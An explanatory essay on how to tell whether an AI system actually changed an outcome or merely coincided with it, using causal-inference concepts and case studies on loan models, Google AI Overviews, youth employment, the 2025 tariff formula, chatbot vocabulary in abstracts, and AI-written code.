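# When an AI system changes an outcome and when it merely coincides with it

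## What does it mean to say that an AI system changed an outcome?

Saying that an AI system changed an outcome means that the outcome would have been different without it. People say this of recommendation feeds, risk scores in courtrooms, software that ranks applicants for housing or loans, and chatbots that discuss politics with voters. Sometimes they are wrong because the outcome would have happened anyway, which is easy to miss when the system was in use and the outcome followed. Distinguishing influence from coincidence is a problem in causal inference, the field that studies how to measure the effects of causes. Statisticians and philosophers developed its basic vocabulary between the 1920s and the 1980s, mostly for field trials, medicines and school programmes, and it applies to software with little change.

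### Five things a claim has to state

If a bank customer says, "The AI got me the loan," nobody can check the claim as it stands, because it leaves five things unspecified.

1. Which system. "The AI" might be the model that scores credit risk, that model together with the cut-off the bank chose, or a chatbot that helped with the form. Versions matter too. Hernán and Robins (2019), in *Causal Inference*, a textbook, make the point with surgery: if a patient would survive a heart transplant by one surgeon and die after a transplant by another, "the effect of a transplant" on that patient has no definite meaning until someone names the surgeon. Two releases of a credit model can differ in the same way.
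2. Compared with what. The comparison condition is the stated alternative to the system as deployed: the bank switches it off, never buys it, or gives the file to a person or an older tool. As Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, put it, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". The customer may be right relative to last year's scorecard and wrong relative to a loan officer, and choosing between such alternatives takes an argument of its own.
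3. Which outcome. The philosopher David Lewis has a useful example here. If Socrates had fled and a lion had eaten him, Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, points out, there would still have been a death of Socrates, but not the death he actually died. Without the model, the customer might still have got a loan, only a week later and at a higher rate. In that case the model changed the date and the rate. It did not change whether she got a loan.
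4. For whom. An effect on the whole pool of applicants can be absent in one group and run the other way in another.
5. Over what period. Someone whom the bank refuses in March may apply again and succeed in June, so a model can change who has a loan after 30 days without changing who has one after a year.

A complete claim, which evidence could contradict, would be that compared with a loan officer using the old scorecard, version 3 of the bank's credit model raised the share of March's branch applicants who had a loan within 30 days.

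### Potential outcomes

Each applicant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome she would have with the system, and Y(0) is the outcome she would have under the comparison condition. If Y is 1 when she gets a loan within 30 days and 0 when she does not, the system's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). This is +1 if she would get a loan only with the system, −1 if she would get one only under the comparison condition, and 0 if her outcome would be the same under both. The average effect is the mean of these differences over a stated group. The system influences an outcome, relative to the stated comparison condition, when its effect is not zero.

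The usual reference for this way of defining effects is Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). Holland thought it was the first paper to apply the idea to the study of causation, though he found that a 1935 paper on crop trials by the statistician Jerzy Neyman had an explicit notation for several possible responses of one plot of land.

Because the bank did use the model, assigning a value to Y(0) means making a claim such as "If the officer had decided alone, he would have turned her down." This is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would have happened had something been otherwise. On Lewis's account, it is true if some possible world in which the officer decides alone and refuses her is closer to the actual world, meaning more similar overall, than any in which he decides alone and lends to her. The relevant world therefore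 has the same file, the same officer and the same week, and lacks only the model. A world in which the bank failed years ago would be less similar. Lewis conceded that overall similarity is vague and that this makes causation vague too. A well-specified comparison condition removes much of this vagueness.

The bank either uses the model on an application or does not, so it can observe only one of the two potential outcomes. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways around it. The first is to try both conditions on the same case, assuming that nothing else relevant changes in between and that the first trial does not affect the second. A person who flicks a light switch off and then on makes these assumptions when she believes she has seen both outcomes. A bank can make them when it runs a file through its model twice, but not when it asks a loan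 officer who has already seen the score to judge the file again. The second way is to estimate the average effect by comparing different people, some with the system and some without, instead of trying to find the effect in a single case, which is harder.

### Ten loan applicants

The ten applicants below are invented, so we can see both columns. In the comparison condition, a loan officer decides without the model. A 1 means the applicant got a loan within 30 days.

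| Applicant | Salaried? | With the model, Y(1) | Officer alone, Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Ben | no | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Cleo | no | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Dan | yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Eva | no | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Finn | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gita | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hal | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Iris | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jon | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

Ada, Ben and Cleo get a loan because of the model, Dan and Eva are denied one because of it, and the other five applicants get the same result they would have without it. The model changed five of the ten outcomes, but its average effect is +0.1, or one extra loan per ten applicants.

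Even a perfect experiment would recover only the two means, 0.6 and 0.5, which are compatible with very different tables. One applicant might have gained a loan while the model made no difference to the other nine, or five might have gained loans and four lost them, so that nine outcomes out of ten changed. Hernán and Robins imagine a starker case, in which 20 people might receive a heart transplant. Ten would die with the operation and ten without it, so the average effect is zero, but the operation would change the outcome for twelve people, killing six and saving six.

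Statisticians once openly disagreed about whether this matters. Holland recounts a 1935 clash between Neyman and R. A. Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design. Fisher's hypothesis of "no effect" meant that the treatment made no difference on any plot of land. Neyman's meant only that the averages were equal, and as long as they were, he found effects on single plots "uninteresting and academic". That attitude is reasonable for wheat but less so for people such as Dan and Eva. Because individual effects can cancel out, an average near zero is weak evidence that a system leaves people's outcomes unchanged.

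The table also assumes that each applicant's outcome depends only on how the bank treats her own file. If the bank has money for only six loans, lending to Ada may leave no money for Dan. An effect of one person's exposure on another person's outcome is called a spillover. When there are spillovers, a single Y(1) per person is no longer enough.

### Confounders and random assignment

Suppose the bank runs the model only on salaried applicants, because the model needs payslips, and an analyst can again see only the outcome that happened for each applicant. Four of the five applicants whose files went through the model (Ada, Dan, Finn, Gita and Hal) got a loan, compared with one of the five whose files went to an officer alone. The difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which looks like a large effect.

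None of the 0.6 difference between users and non-users is an effect of the model. Among the five salaried applicants, the model got Ada a loan and lost Dan his, so its average effect on them was zero. The officer alone would also have lent to four of the five. In general, the raw difference between users and non-users equals the average effect among the users plus the gap that would have existed between the groups if nobody had used the system. Here the average effect is 0 and the gap is 0.6. Salary is a confounder, meaning that it affects both whether the system is used and the outcome, so the two can be correlated even if neither influences the other. Holland called the raw difference the "prima facie" causal effect to distinguish it from the real one.

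The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation on models that can be used to reason about interventions. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention as setting a variable to a value from outside, whatever its value was before, and stresses that this differs from observing the variable at that value. Pearl's notation marks an intervention with the word "do". In the loan example, the probability of a loan when the file went through the model, P(loan | model), is 0.8. The probability of a loan if the bank put every file through the model, P(loan | do(model)), is 0.6. Without the model, the corresponding figures are 0.2 and 0.5. A claim that the model influenced lending is about the "do" figures, but a bank's ordinary records contain the observed ones.

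Random assignment is a way to get the "do" figures from real files. Suppose the bank draws lots to decide which five applications go through the model. The lots are unrelated to the applicants' salaries, their other traits, recorded or not, and their potential outcomes. The applicants who draw the model are then, on average, a fair sample of everyone's Y(1), and the rest are a fair sample of everyone's Y(0), so the difference between the groups estimates the average effect.

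The qualifier "on average" matters because a single random draw can still mislead. There are 252 ways to draw five applicants out of ten, and the mean difference over all of them is exactly 0.1, but one of those draws picks the five salaried applicants and gives the misleading 0.6 again. Randomisation removes the systematic link between exposure and everything else, but it takes a large number of applicants to keep chance imbalances like this one small.

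Institutions often will not randomise, for legal or practical reasons. Rubin concluded that researchers should randomise whenever they can, but that carefully controlled comparisons without randomisation are in many cases reasonable and necessary. Such comparisons also assume that the analyst has measured the confounders or found some other way to cancel their effects.

### When people ignore the assignment

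People do not always follow their random assignment. Suppose the bank assigns 1,000 files at random to officers who have access to the model's score and another 1,000 to officers who do not. In the first group, the officers open the score for only 600 files. The first group ends with 560 loans and the second with 500.

An intention-to-treat estimate compares the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. Here it is 56% − 50%, or 6 percentage points. Comparing the 600 files where an officer actually looked with all the others could reintroduce a confounder that the lottery had removed, because officers may look mainly when a file is doubtful, and doubtful files have different prospects to begin with.

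However, the estimate measures the effect of providing access to the score, not the effect of reading it. If we also assume that access matters only through reading and that nobody in the second group saw a score, the 60 extra loans must all come from the 600 opened files, so the average effect of reading is 10 points among those files. Without those assumptions, the experiment supports only the 6-point effect of access. If that figure had been close to zero, it could have been because the score does not influence the officers who read it or because hardly anyone opened it.

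### Coincidence, and what influence is not

An AI system merely coincides with an outcome when the system was in place and the outcome occurred, but the outcome would have been the same under the comparison condition, or Y(1) = Y(0). Hernán and Robins illustrate the contrast with two imaginary patients who receive new hearts. Zeus dies within five days but would have lived without the transplant, so the operation changed whether he survived. Hera is alive five days later and would have been alive without the transplant too, so the operation merely coincided with her survival.

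If the bank puts all ten files through the model, Finn, Gita and Hal are in Hera's position. The model approves six loans, but an officer deciding alone would also have approved these three, so compared with that officer, the model's approval only coincides with the outcome. Compared with a bank that has dismissed its officers and has no other way to process a file, the model might well count as having influenced the same three loans.

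Lewis used the word "cause" more broadly. He called the relation defined above causal dependence, and he allowed that a chain of such dependences can make one event a cause of another that would have happened anyway. Cases with a backup cause posed enough problems for his theory that he later proposed a fairly radical revision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts. Influence here means the narrower relation, a difference between two potential outcomes.

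Proving that an AI system was used doesn't prove that it influenced the outcome. A log entry can prove that the model scored Finn's file, but not what the officer would have done without the score.

Predicting an outcome is also different from influencing it. A barometer reading depends on air pressure, to borrow an example from Lewis, but tampering with the barometer doesn't change the weather. Similarly, a model might forecast every officer's decision correctly but influence none of them if no one ever saw the forecasts. Some counterfactuals about predictions are easy to confuse with claims of influence. For example, banks can tell a rejected applicant something like "with a higher income, your application would have passed". Shmueli and colleagues explain that such statements describe which changes to the inputs would flip a model's output, and that they rest on correlations in the training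 data, which may not match how things work in the world. To ask about influence, one would instead vary the model and keep the applicant fixed.

Blaming a model requires more than showing that it influenced the outcome. Lewis noted that people single out one cause as "the" cause, often because it is abnormal, under human control or bad, and he set that habit aside as "invidious discrimination" among causes. Ada's loan may depend on the model, her tidy accounts and the bank's decision to lend that month, and showing that each had an influence does not rank them. Dan lost his loan because of the model, relative to the officer, but whether anyone wronged him depends on other facts, such as whether he could have repaid it.

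## Why is it not enough that the change came after the system?

Comparing an outcome before and after an AI system arrives shows the system's effect only if the outcome would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose half of the bank's applicants got a loan within 30 days in February, the bank started using its credit model on 1 March, and 56% of applicants got one within 30 days in April. An analyst who attributes the six-point rise to the model assumes that April's figure would have matched February's without it. That assumption is rarely safe for a bank. Logicians call this mistake *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this".

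### What else a date can pick up

The figure may already have been changing. If the share of applicants with a loan had risen by three points a month all winter, that trend would have taken it to 56% in April without any model. An analyst who plots the earlier months will usually notice this.

Comparing loan approvals with earlier months is not enough to show that the software caused a rise if something else also changed in March. If the central bank cut interest rates the week the software was installed, repayments would have become cheaper, more applicants could have afforded them, and officers working by hand would have approved more loans too. The same problem arises if a bank reorganises its loan department on the day it installs the software, since either change could have affected approvals.

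Comparing adopters with non-adopters accounts for a rate cut, which reaches every branch, but not for changes already under way at the adopters that also led them to use the model. Suppose each branch decides for itself whether to use the model, and the branches most eager to use it have new managers who have just hired more loan officers. After March, approvals rise faster in these branches than in the others, but they would have done so without the model.

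Regression to the mean is harder to spot because it can happen when no underlying conditions have changed. Suppose 100 branches each make 200 loans a quarter, and every loan has a 5% chance of default. The ten branches with the worst quarter will average a default rate of nearly 8% by luck alone. If head office sends the model to those ten, their default rate will probably fall back to about 5% in the next quarter, but it would have fallen just as far without the model. Organisations often buy a new system after an unusually bad spell, so this error tends to make the system look more effective than it is.

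Finally, an analyst can choose the start date after looking at the data. Software has many possible start dates, such as the announcement, the pilot, the full launch and each later version. If the model has no effect and the analyst tests 20 dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of finding at least one "significant" break is 64% when the tests are independent. Tests on neighbouring months overlap, which lowers the figure, but an analyst who reports only the date with the strongest result still overstates the evidence.

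### Wikipedia before and after Google's summaries

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written answers on the search results page, usually above the links. Google added them to its default search page in the United States in May 2024. Publishers complain that people who read the answer no longer visit the sites it draws on, while Google says the summaries and their links send people to useful pages.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses public monthly counts of visits from search engines to one large publisher, Wikipedia. Across 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German, the average English article received 4,222 such visits a month from December 2023 to April 2024 and 3,559 a month from May to December 2024. A publisher with only these two numbers might blame Google for the entire 15.7% fall.

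However, visits to the German versions of the same articles fell by 10.8%, from 624 to 557, although Google did not turn on AI Overviews by default in Germany until 2025. Something other than that rollout therefore reduced German traffic in 2024, and it may well have reduced English traffic too.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed one. The comparison has to be proportional rather than in raw visits, because English articles have almost seven times the traffic of German ones and so have far more visits to lose. English traffic ended at 0.843 of its earlier level and German traffic at 0.892. If English articles had followed the German ones, their average would have fallen from 4,222 visits to about 3,764 (4,222 × 0.892). The actual average of 3,559 is 5.45% below that.

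Their statistical model does the same thing article by article:

expected visits = exp(α + δ + β × English × After)

α is a constant for each article in each language, so it accounts for some articles always being more popular than others. δ is a constant for each month, so it accounts for anything that moves both languages in the same proportion. "English × After" equals 1 for English articles from May 2024 onward and 0 otherwise, so β measures how far English traffic departed from the trend the two languages shared. The estimate of β is −0.0561, and exp(−0.0561) is about 0.9455, which is the same 5.45% fall.

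The authors repeated the comparison with French and, up to July 2024, with Japanese, as Google launched the summaries in Japan that August.

| Comparison edition | Change in English visits | Change in comparison edition | English relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −15.7% | −10.8% | −5.45% |
| French | −15.8% | −11.5% | −4.82% |
| Japanese (to July 2024) | −15.2% | +1.5% | −16.53% |

The English figure hardly changes from row to row, so almost all the variation in the last column comes from the choice of comparison edition. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan rely on German and French, citing research that people in Germany, France and the United States look for information online in similar ways. They treat the Japanese result only as support for the direction of the effect, because the readership differs more and the period is shorter. That seems right, but it means the size of the estimate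 is only as reliable as the argument for the comparison group.

### Parallel trends

The argument assumes that, without AI Overviews, English traffic would have changed in the same proportion as German traffic. This is called the parallel trends assumption. The two editions can differ in size, popularity and readership, as long as those differences stay constant. No one can check the assumption directly, because it is about what English traffic would have been in 2024 without the summaries.

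The comparison between language editions could fail in several ways. Germany hosted the European football championship in the summer of 2024 and France hosted the Olympics, and either event could have lifted searches in one language more than in English. Similar results from both editions make a purely German or purely French explanation less likely, but they don't rule out something that affected only English readers. If English readers took up chatbots faster than German and French readers that summer, the lost visits would appear in both comparisons as an effect of AI Overviews.

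The seasons could also distort the comparison. The "before" months run from December to April and the "after" months from May to December, so only December appears in both. If English traffic normally dips more in the summer than German traffic, perhaps because schools and universities close for longer, that difference would look like an effect. Data from the summer of 2023 would help settle this.

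Researchers can check whether the editions moved together before the launch. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found no significant straight-line drift between English and either German or French over the five earlier months. They also ran a placebo test that treated March 2024 as the launch date and used only data up to April. It found no significant fall in English traffic, which is evidence against a decline that was already under way, but the test can't detect a summer dip because its data end in April.

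The match was less close month by month. Some of the differences before May were statistically distinguishable from zero, and English traffic had been gaining on French. If that gain would have continued without the summaries, then they reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 11% relative to French, rather than 4.82%. The same calculation with German gives about 5%, close to the main estimate.

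The paper also tests how badly parallel trends would have to fail before the result disappeared. It lets the gap between the editions drift in every month after the launch, by up to a given fraction of the largest monthly change seen before it. The evidence for a fall survives drifts of up to 40% of that change for German and 35% for French. The paper presents this as considerable robustness, because such drifts could add up over eight months. But the evidence would not survive a drift as large as one that had occurred within the previous five months. The evidence favours a real decline, but the 5% estimate is much less certain than its reported precision suggests.

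### Hiding the summary at random

An experiment can avoid most of these worries by making the comparison within the same weeks. In Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

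- 396 people saw Google's results as usual, including any AI summary.
- For 374 people, the extension removed the summary and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- For 295 people, the extension redirected every search to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page.

Any news event, seasonal habit or change to Google's software during those weeks affected the first two groups alike. Over 95% of people in each of these groups noticed no change to their search page or were unsure, so guessing the study's purpose is unlikely to explain any difference in their clicks.

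About 42% of searches triggered a summary. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, excluding sponsored links, while people for whom the extension hid it clicked 0.61 times. On searches that triggered no summary, the extension had nothing to hide, and the groups clicked at nearly the same rate, 0.63 and 0.66. If the extension had changed behaviour in some other way, such as by slowing down the page, the groups should have differed on these searches too.

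People who find searching easier might search more, so fewer clicks per search need not mean fewer clicks overall. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, which averaged about 98 per person with the summaries on.

The AI Mode group shows how an experiment can lose the benefit of random assignment. Counting all searches, people in this group clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people who saw the ordinary page. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who remained were no longer a random sample. Agarwal and Sen rightly call this result exploratory. They are similarly careful about the summary's position on the page. Hiding the summary made a large difference when Google had put it at the very top and none when it was lower down. But Google may choose the position differently for different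 kinds of question, so the result doesn't prove that moving a summary down would restore the clicks.

The day before the experiment began, the two researchers filed a public plan in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) that named the three groups, the dates and the main outcomes. This left them less room to choose a convenient analysis afterwards than someone looking back at a product launch would have. They planned for about 1,500 people and ended up with fewer.

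### Why 60%, 38% and 5% do not conflict

Hiding the summary raised clicks from 0.38 to 0.61. That difference is 60% of 0.38 but 38% of 0.61. The question is how showing the summary changes clicks relative to a page without one, so the right base is 0.61, and the effect is a 38% drop.

That was the April 2026 draft. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), the later version, reports a fall of 39.8% in its abstract, which corresponds to a rise of about 66% when the summary is hidden. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the June revision reports 0.37 clicks with the summary and 0.62 without, from a slightly smaller set of searches.

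The gap between roughly 5% and roughly 40% is much larger, and it exists because the two studies asked different questions.

| | Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | Agarwal and Sen |
|---|---|---|
| System | Summaries on by default in the United States | A summary on a search that triggers one |
| Comparison condition | No US launch | The same search page with the summary hidden |
| Outcome | Monthly visits from search engines to English Wikipedia | Clicks per search to any outside website, without sponsored links |
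| For whom | English Wikipedia's readers everywhere | US desktop users who agreed to install the extension |
| Period | May to December 2024 | Two weeks per person in early 2026 |
| Effect | −5.45% (German), −4.82% (French) | −38% (April draft), −39.8% (later version) |

The Wikipedia estimate resembles an intention-to-treat estimate because it covers many readers who never saw a summary. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, some readers use other search engines, and Google shows summaries on only some searches. The 38% figure leaves out every search without a summary. Even within the experiment, including those searches shrinks the effect to about 19%, with 0.64 clicks per search when summaries were hidden and 0.52 when they were on.

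A rough calculation suggests that the two results are compatible. If the summaries affected only American readers, and these readers account for 40% of the search visits, then a 5.45% loss overall is a loss of about 14% among Americans. If a summary reduces visits by 38%, summaries would have had to appear on about 36% of the American searches that would otherwise have led to Wikipedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could not see which searches displayed a summary, so the true share in 2024 is unknown, but 36% is not far from the 42% of all searches in the 2026 experiment. Wikipedia may also lose more visits per summary than other sites, because a summary can replace the short factual answers it offers, or fewer, because it is among the sources that summaries cite most often.

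A publisher that wants to know how the launch affected its traffic needs an estimate of the first kind, preferably for its own site. The experiment is better evidence that the summary itself, rather than something else in 2024, makes people click less. But it can't measure what happens when millions of people get summaries at once and publishers respond, for instance by writing less or blocking Google.

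### Young workers since ChatGPT

It is still unclear whether AI has reduced employment among young people. No one can withhold AI from a random half of the labour market, so the answer depends on comparisons like the Wikipedia one.

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far a large language model could take over or assist with their tasks. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with young workers' employment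 in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81, the same calculation as for the Wikipedia ratios).

Earlier versions of the study led with estimates of 13% and then 16%, from regressions that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Those estimates aren't directly comparable with the current 19%, which comes from a simpler measure. On that measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later.

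Comparing young people with each other excludes anything that hit all young workers equally, such as a generally poor market for beginners. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations, which makes it hard to blame something that hit exposed occupations at every age. The gap among young workers persists when technology firms and computer jobs are left out, so a slump in the technology industry does not fully explain it. The gap also remains after adjusting for occupations' exposure to interest rate rises, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. This counts against the view of Google economists, reported by Fortune (2026), that interest rates are to blame.

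Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the 19% as a description, not a causal estimate. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, so the two groups may not have followed parallel trends without AI. The researchers reply that the exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. The gap also shrinks when they account for how much education an occupation requires. That might mean that education, not AI, explains part of the gap, or that AI reduces employment mainly in jobs that need a degree, in which case the adjustment removes some of the real effect. National surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do.

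The most developed rival explanation is remote work. Beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, so hiring them becomes less attractive when everyone works from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) points out that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. The rank correlation between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work is 0.77. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and janitors near the bottom. A study that measures only one kind of exposure may therefore pick up the effect of the other.

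Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart. When they considered both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that, relative to carpenters, remote work has shifted about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts from junior to senior.

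The timing gives their argument some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* emphasises that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022. ChatGPT appeared months later, so it could not have started the decline, though it could have deepened or prolonged it. Lambert and Schindler also doubt that November 2022 is a sensible start date, since firms would have needed time to adopt the technology before it changed whom they hired.

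The joint analysis depends on occupations that score high on one exposure and low on the other, and these are a minority because the two exposures have a correlation of 0.77. If the AI ratings were a much poorer measure of real exposure than the remote-work ratings, the analysis could attribute an effect of AI to remote work. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulations and concluded that the error in the AI ratings would have to be implausibly large to explain their results. They also found that firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors, which is more direct evidence than a rating of what people could do from home.

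Their result only partly conflicts with the payroll figures. They studied the junior share of new hires up to 2025, whereas the 19% concerns the number of young people in work up to June 2026, and they say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI on the labour market. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for remote work, partly using data from Lambert and Schindler, and still found a gap. Their comparison with experienced workers is weaker evidence against remote work than against interest rates, because remote work is thought to harm beginners in particular. Two other findings are harder to explain by remote work. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mostly complements the worker. The gap was also still widening in 2026, years after the shift to working from home.

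Further studies have not settled the matter. Temple University (2026) reported that its economist Joshua Mask found no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations among people new to the labour market. Lambert and Schindler cite Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked surveys of actual AI use to employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The Danish result is stronger evidence against a large early effect on Danish workers than against an effect on American graduates in 2026.

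Researchers could compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, instead of relying on ratings of what AI could do in each occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this promising but warn that firms do not adopt AI at random and may act before the technology arrives. A firm that has already decided to employ fewer juniors might buy AI tools to cover their work. Its records would then show the tools arriving before the number of juniors fell, even though the decision to cut their jobs came before both.

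## Does proof that AI was used show that it made a difference?

Proof that AI was used, such as the log entry for Finn's loan, does not show that it made a difference. Public arguments about AI often rely on weaker evidence than a log. People cite a text that resembles a chatbot's, the amount of work that went through an AI tool, or users' belief that it helped them. All of this can be accurate without showing what would have happened under the comparison condition.

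### A tariff formula that chatbots also suggest

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced new US tariffs, with different rates for many countries. The writer James Surowiecki worked out that he could reproduce the rates by dividing the US trade deficit with a country by that country's exports to the United States and halving the result. If a country sells Americans $100 billion of goods and buys $40 billion from them, the deficit is $60 billion, the ratio is 60% and the tariff is 30%. *Trump's tariff numbers appear to have been calculated* (Confino, 2025) reported that a memo from the US trade representative's office acknowledged the method. According to the newspaper Dawn, the White House objected to Surowiecki's account and published its own formula, which Politico thought looked like a dressed-up version of his.

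People on X then noticed that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave versions of this formula to anyone who wanted an easy way to fix trade deficits. The Verge tried it and got similar answers. Fortune (2025) called AI the "best guess" about the formula's origin, and the trade publication Computing ran the headline *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations*. But the match between the formulas has at least three possible explanations:

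- An official asked a chatbot for a formula, and the administration adopted the answer.
- The officials and the chatbots drew on a common source. Dividing the deficit by imports is an obvious calculation for anyone who wants to eliminate trade deficits country by country, and chatbots learn from what people have written about trade.
- Officials chose the formula first and consulted a chatbot afterwards, perhaps to check it or to write the explanation.

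How strongly the match supports a chatbot source depends on how likely officials were to choose the formula by themselves. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that the source was a chatbot, and thinks a chatbot would suggest this formula nine times out of ten. If officials working alone would have chosen it six times out of ten, the match raises the probability of a chatbot source only to 60%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If they would have chosen it once in a hundred times, the probability rises to about 99%. Testing chatbots helps to estimate how often they would suggest the formula, but not how often officials would choose it by themselves.

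The prompts also made a match more likely. One of them, which the forum user af78 copied, asked ChatGPT for tariffs of at least 10% that would put the United States on an even footing over its trade deficit. Since the prompt already mentioned the deficit and the 10% minimum, it is no surprise that the answer included them.

Dated drafts and chat logs would be much better evidence. If the formula appeared in a draft before anyone consulted a chatbot, the chatbot was not its source. If earlier drafts used another method and the new one first appeared in a chatbot's answer, the chatbot was probably the source. A peculiar mistake in both formulas would also be stronger evidence than shared simple arithmetic, just as teachers who suspect copying look for identical wrong answers.

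Even a log proving that the ratio came from the chatbot would not show whether the chatbot influenced the tariffs. An official without a chatbot might have used the same ratio and arrived at the same rates. If he would instead have matched the tariffs each country actually charged, the chatbot changed the rates, although Trump might have imposed tariffs of some size either way.

### Excess words in research abstracts

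Resemblance is more informative across millions of texts, because researchers can compare them with texts from before chatbots were common. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For each word, they calculated two numbers:

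- p, the share of 2024 abstracts that contained the word.
- q, the share that would have contained it if the change from 2021 to 2022 had continued in a straight line.

The projection excludes 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected that year's abstracts. If a word appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022, its projected share for 2024 (q) is 13%. If its actual share (p) was 18%, the excess, p − q, is 5 percentage points.

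"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected. Almost all of the 454 excess words in 2024 were style words, whereas those of earlier years were mostly tied to a subject, such as "ebola" in 2015 or "remdesivir" during the pandemic.

Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a set of these words, so that an abstract containing several was counted only once. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. For computation papers from China, the figure was at least 41%. These are lower bounds because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words.

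The projection has the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison, although a rival explanation would have to account for hundreds of style words rising together. Some authors may also have picked up "delve" from their reading without ever using a chatbot. Kobak and colleagues expect this borrowing to be much smaller and slower than direct use, but their method cannot separate the two, so 13.5% is a secure lower bound on use only if that expectation is right.

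If the projection is sound, language models influenced the vocabulary of these abstracts, but not necessarily the findings. A researcher who asks ChatGPT to polish the abstract of a drug trial can report the same result in different words. Another researcher might take her whole hypothesis from a chatbot and write the paper herself, leaving no marker words. The estimates were about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for South Korea, but Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may simply be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words. To find out whether AI changes findings, researchers would have to compare findings made with and without it, for instance by giving a random half of research teams access.

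### Share of code and pace of development

Software companies can trace much of their code to whoever or whatever wrote it, so there is less doubt about whether AI was used. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

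In September, however, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. These statements are compatible because they are about different outcomes. The 80% is Claude's share of the lines merged, and engineers might otherwise have written many of those lines themselves. The system card compares the pace of development with what it would have been without AI. AI could still have had a smaller effect, such as making development 1.5 times as fast.

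Faster coding might not double the pace, partly because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation. If coding takes up a fraction f of the total time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. For example, if coding takes 40% of the time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.54 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic says human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

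Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If Anthropic would never have spent four years on this, Claude caused the drop in errors but did not save the company four years of work.

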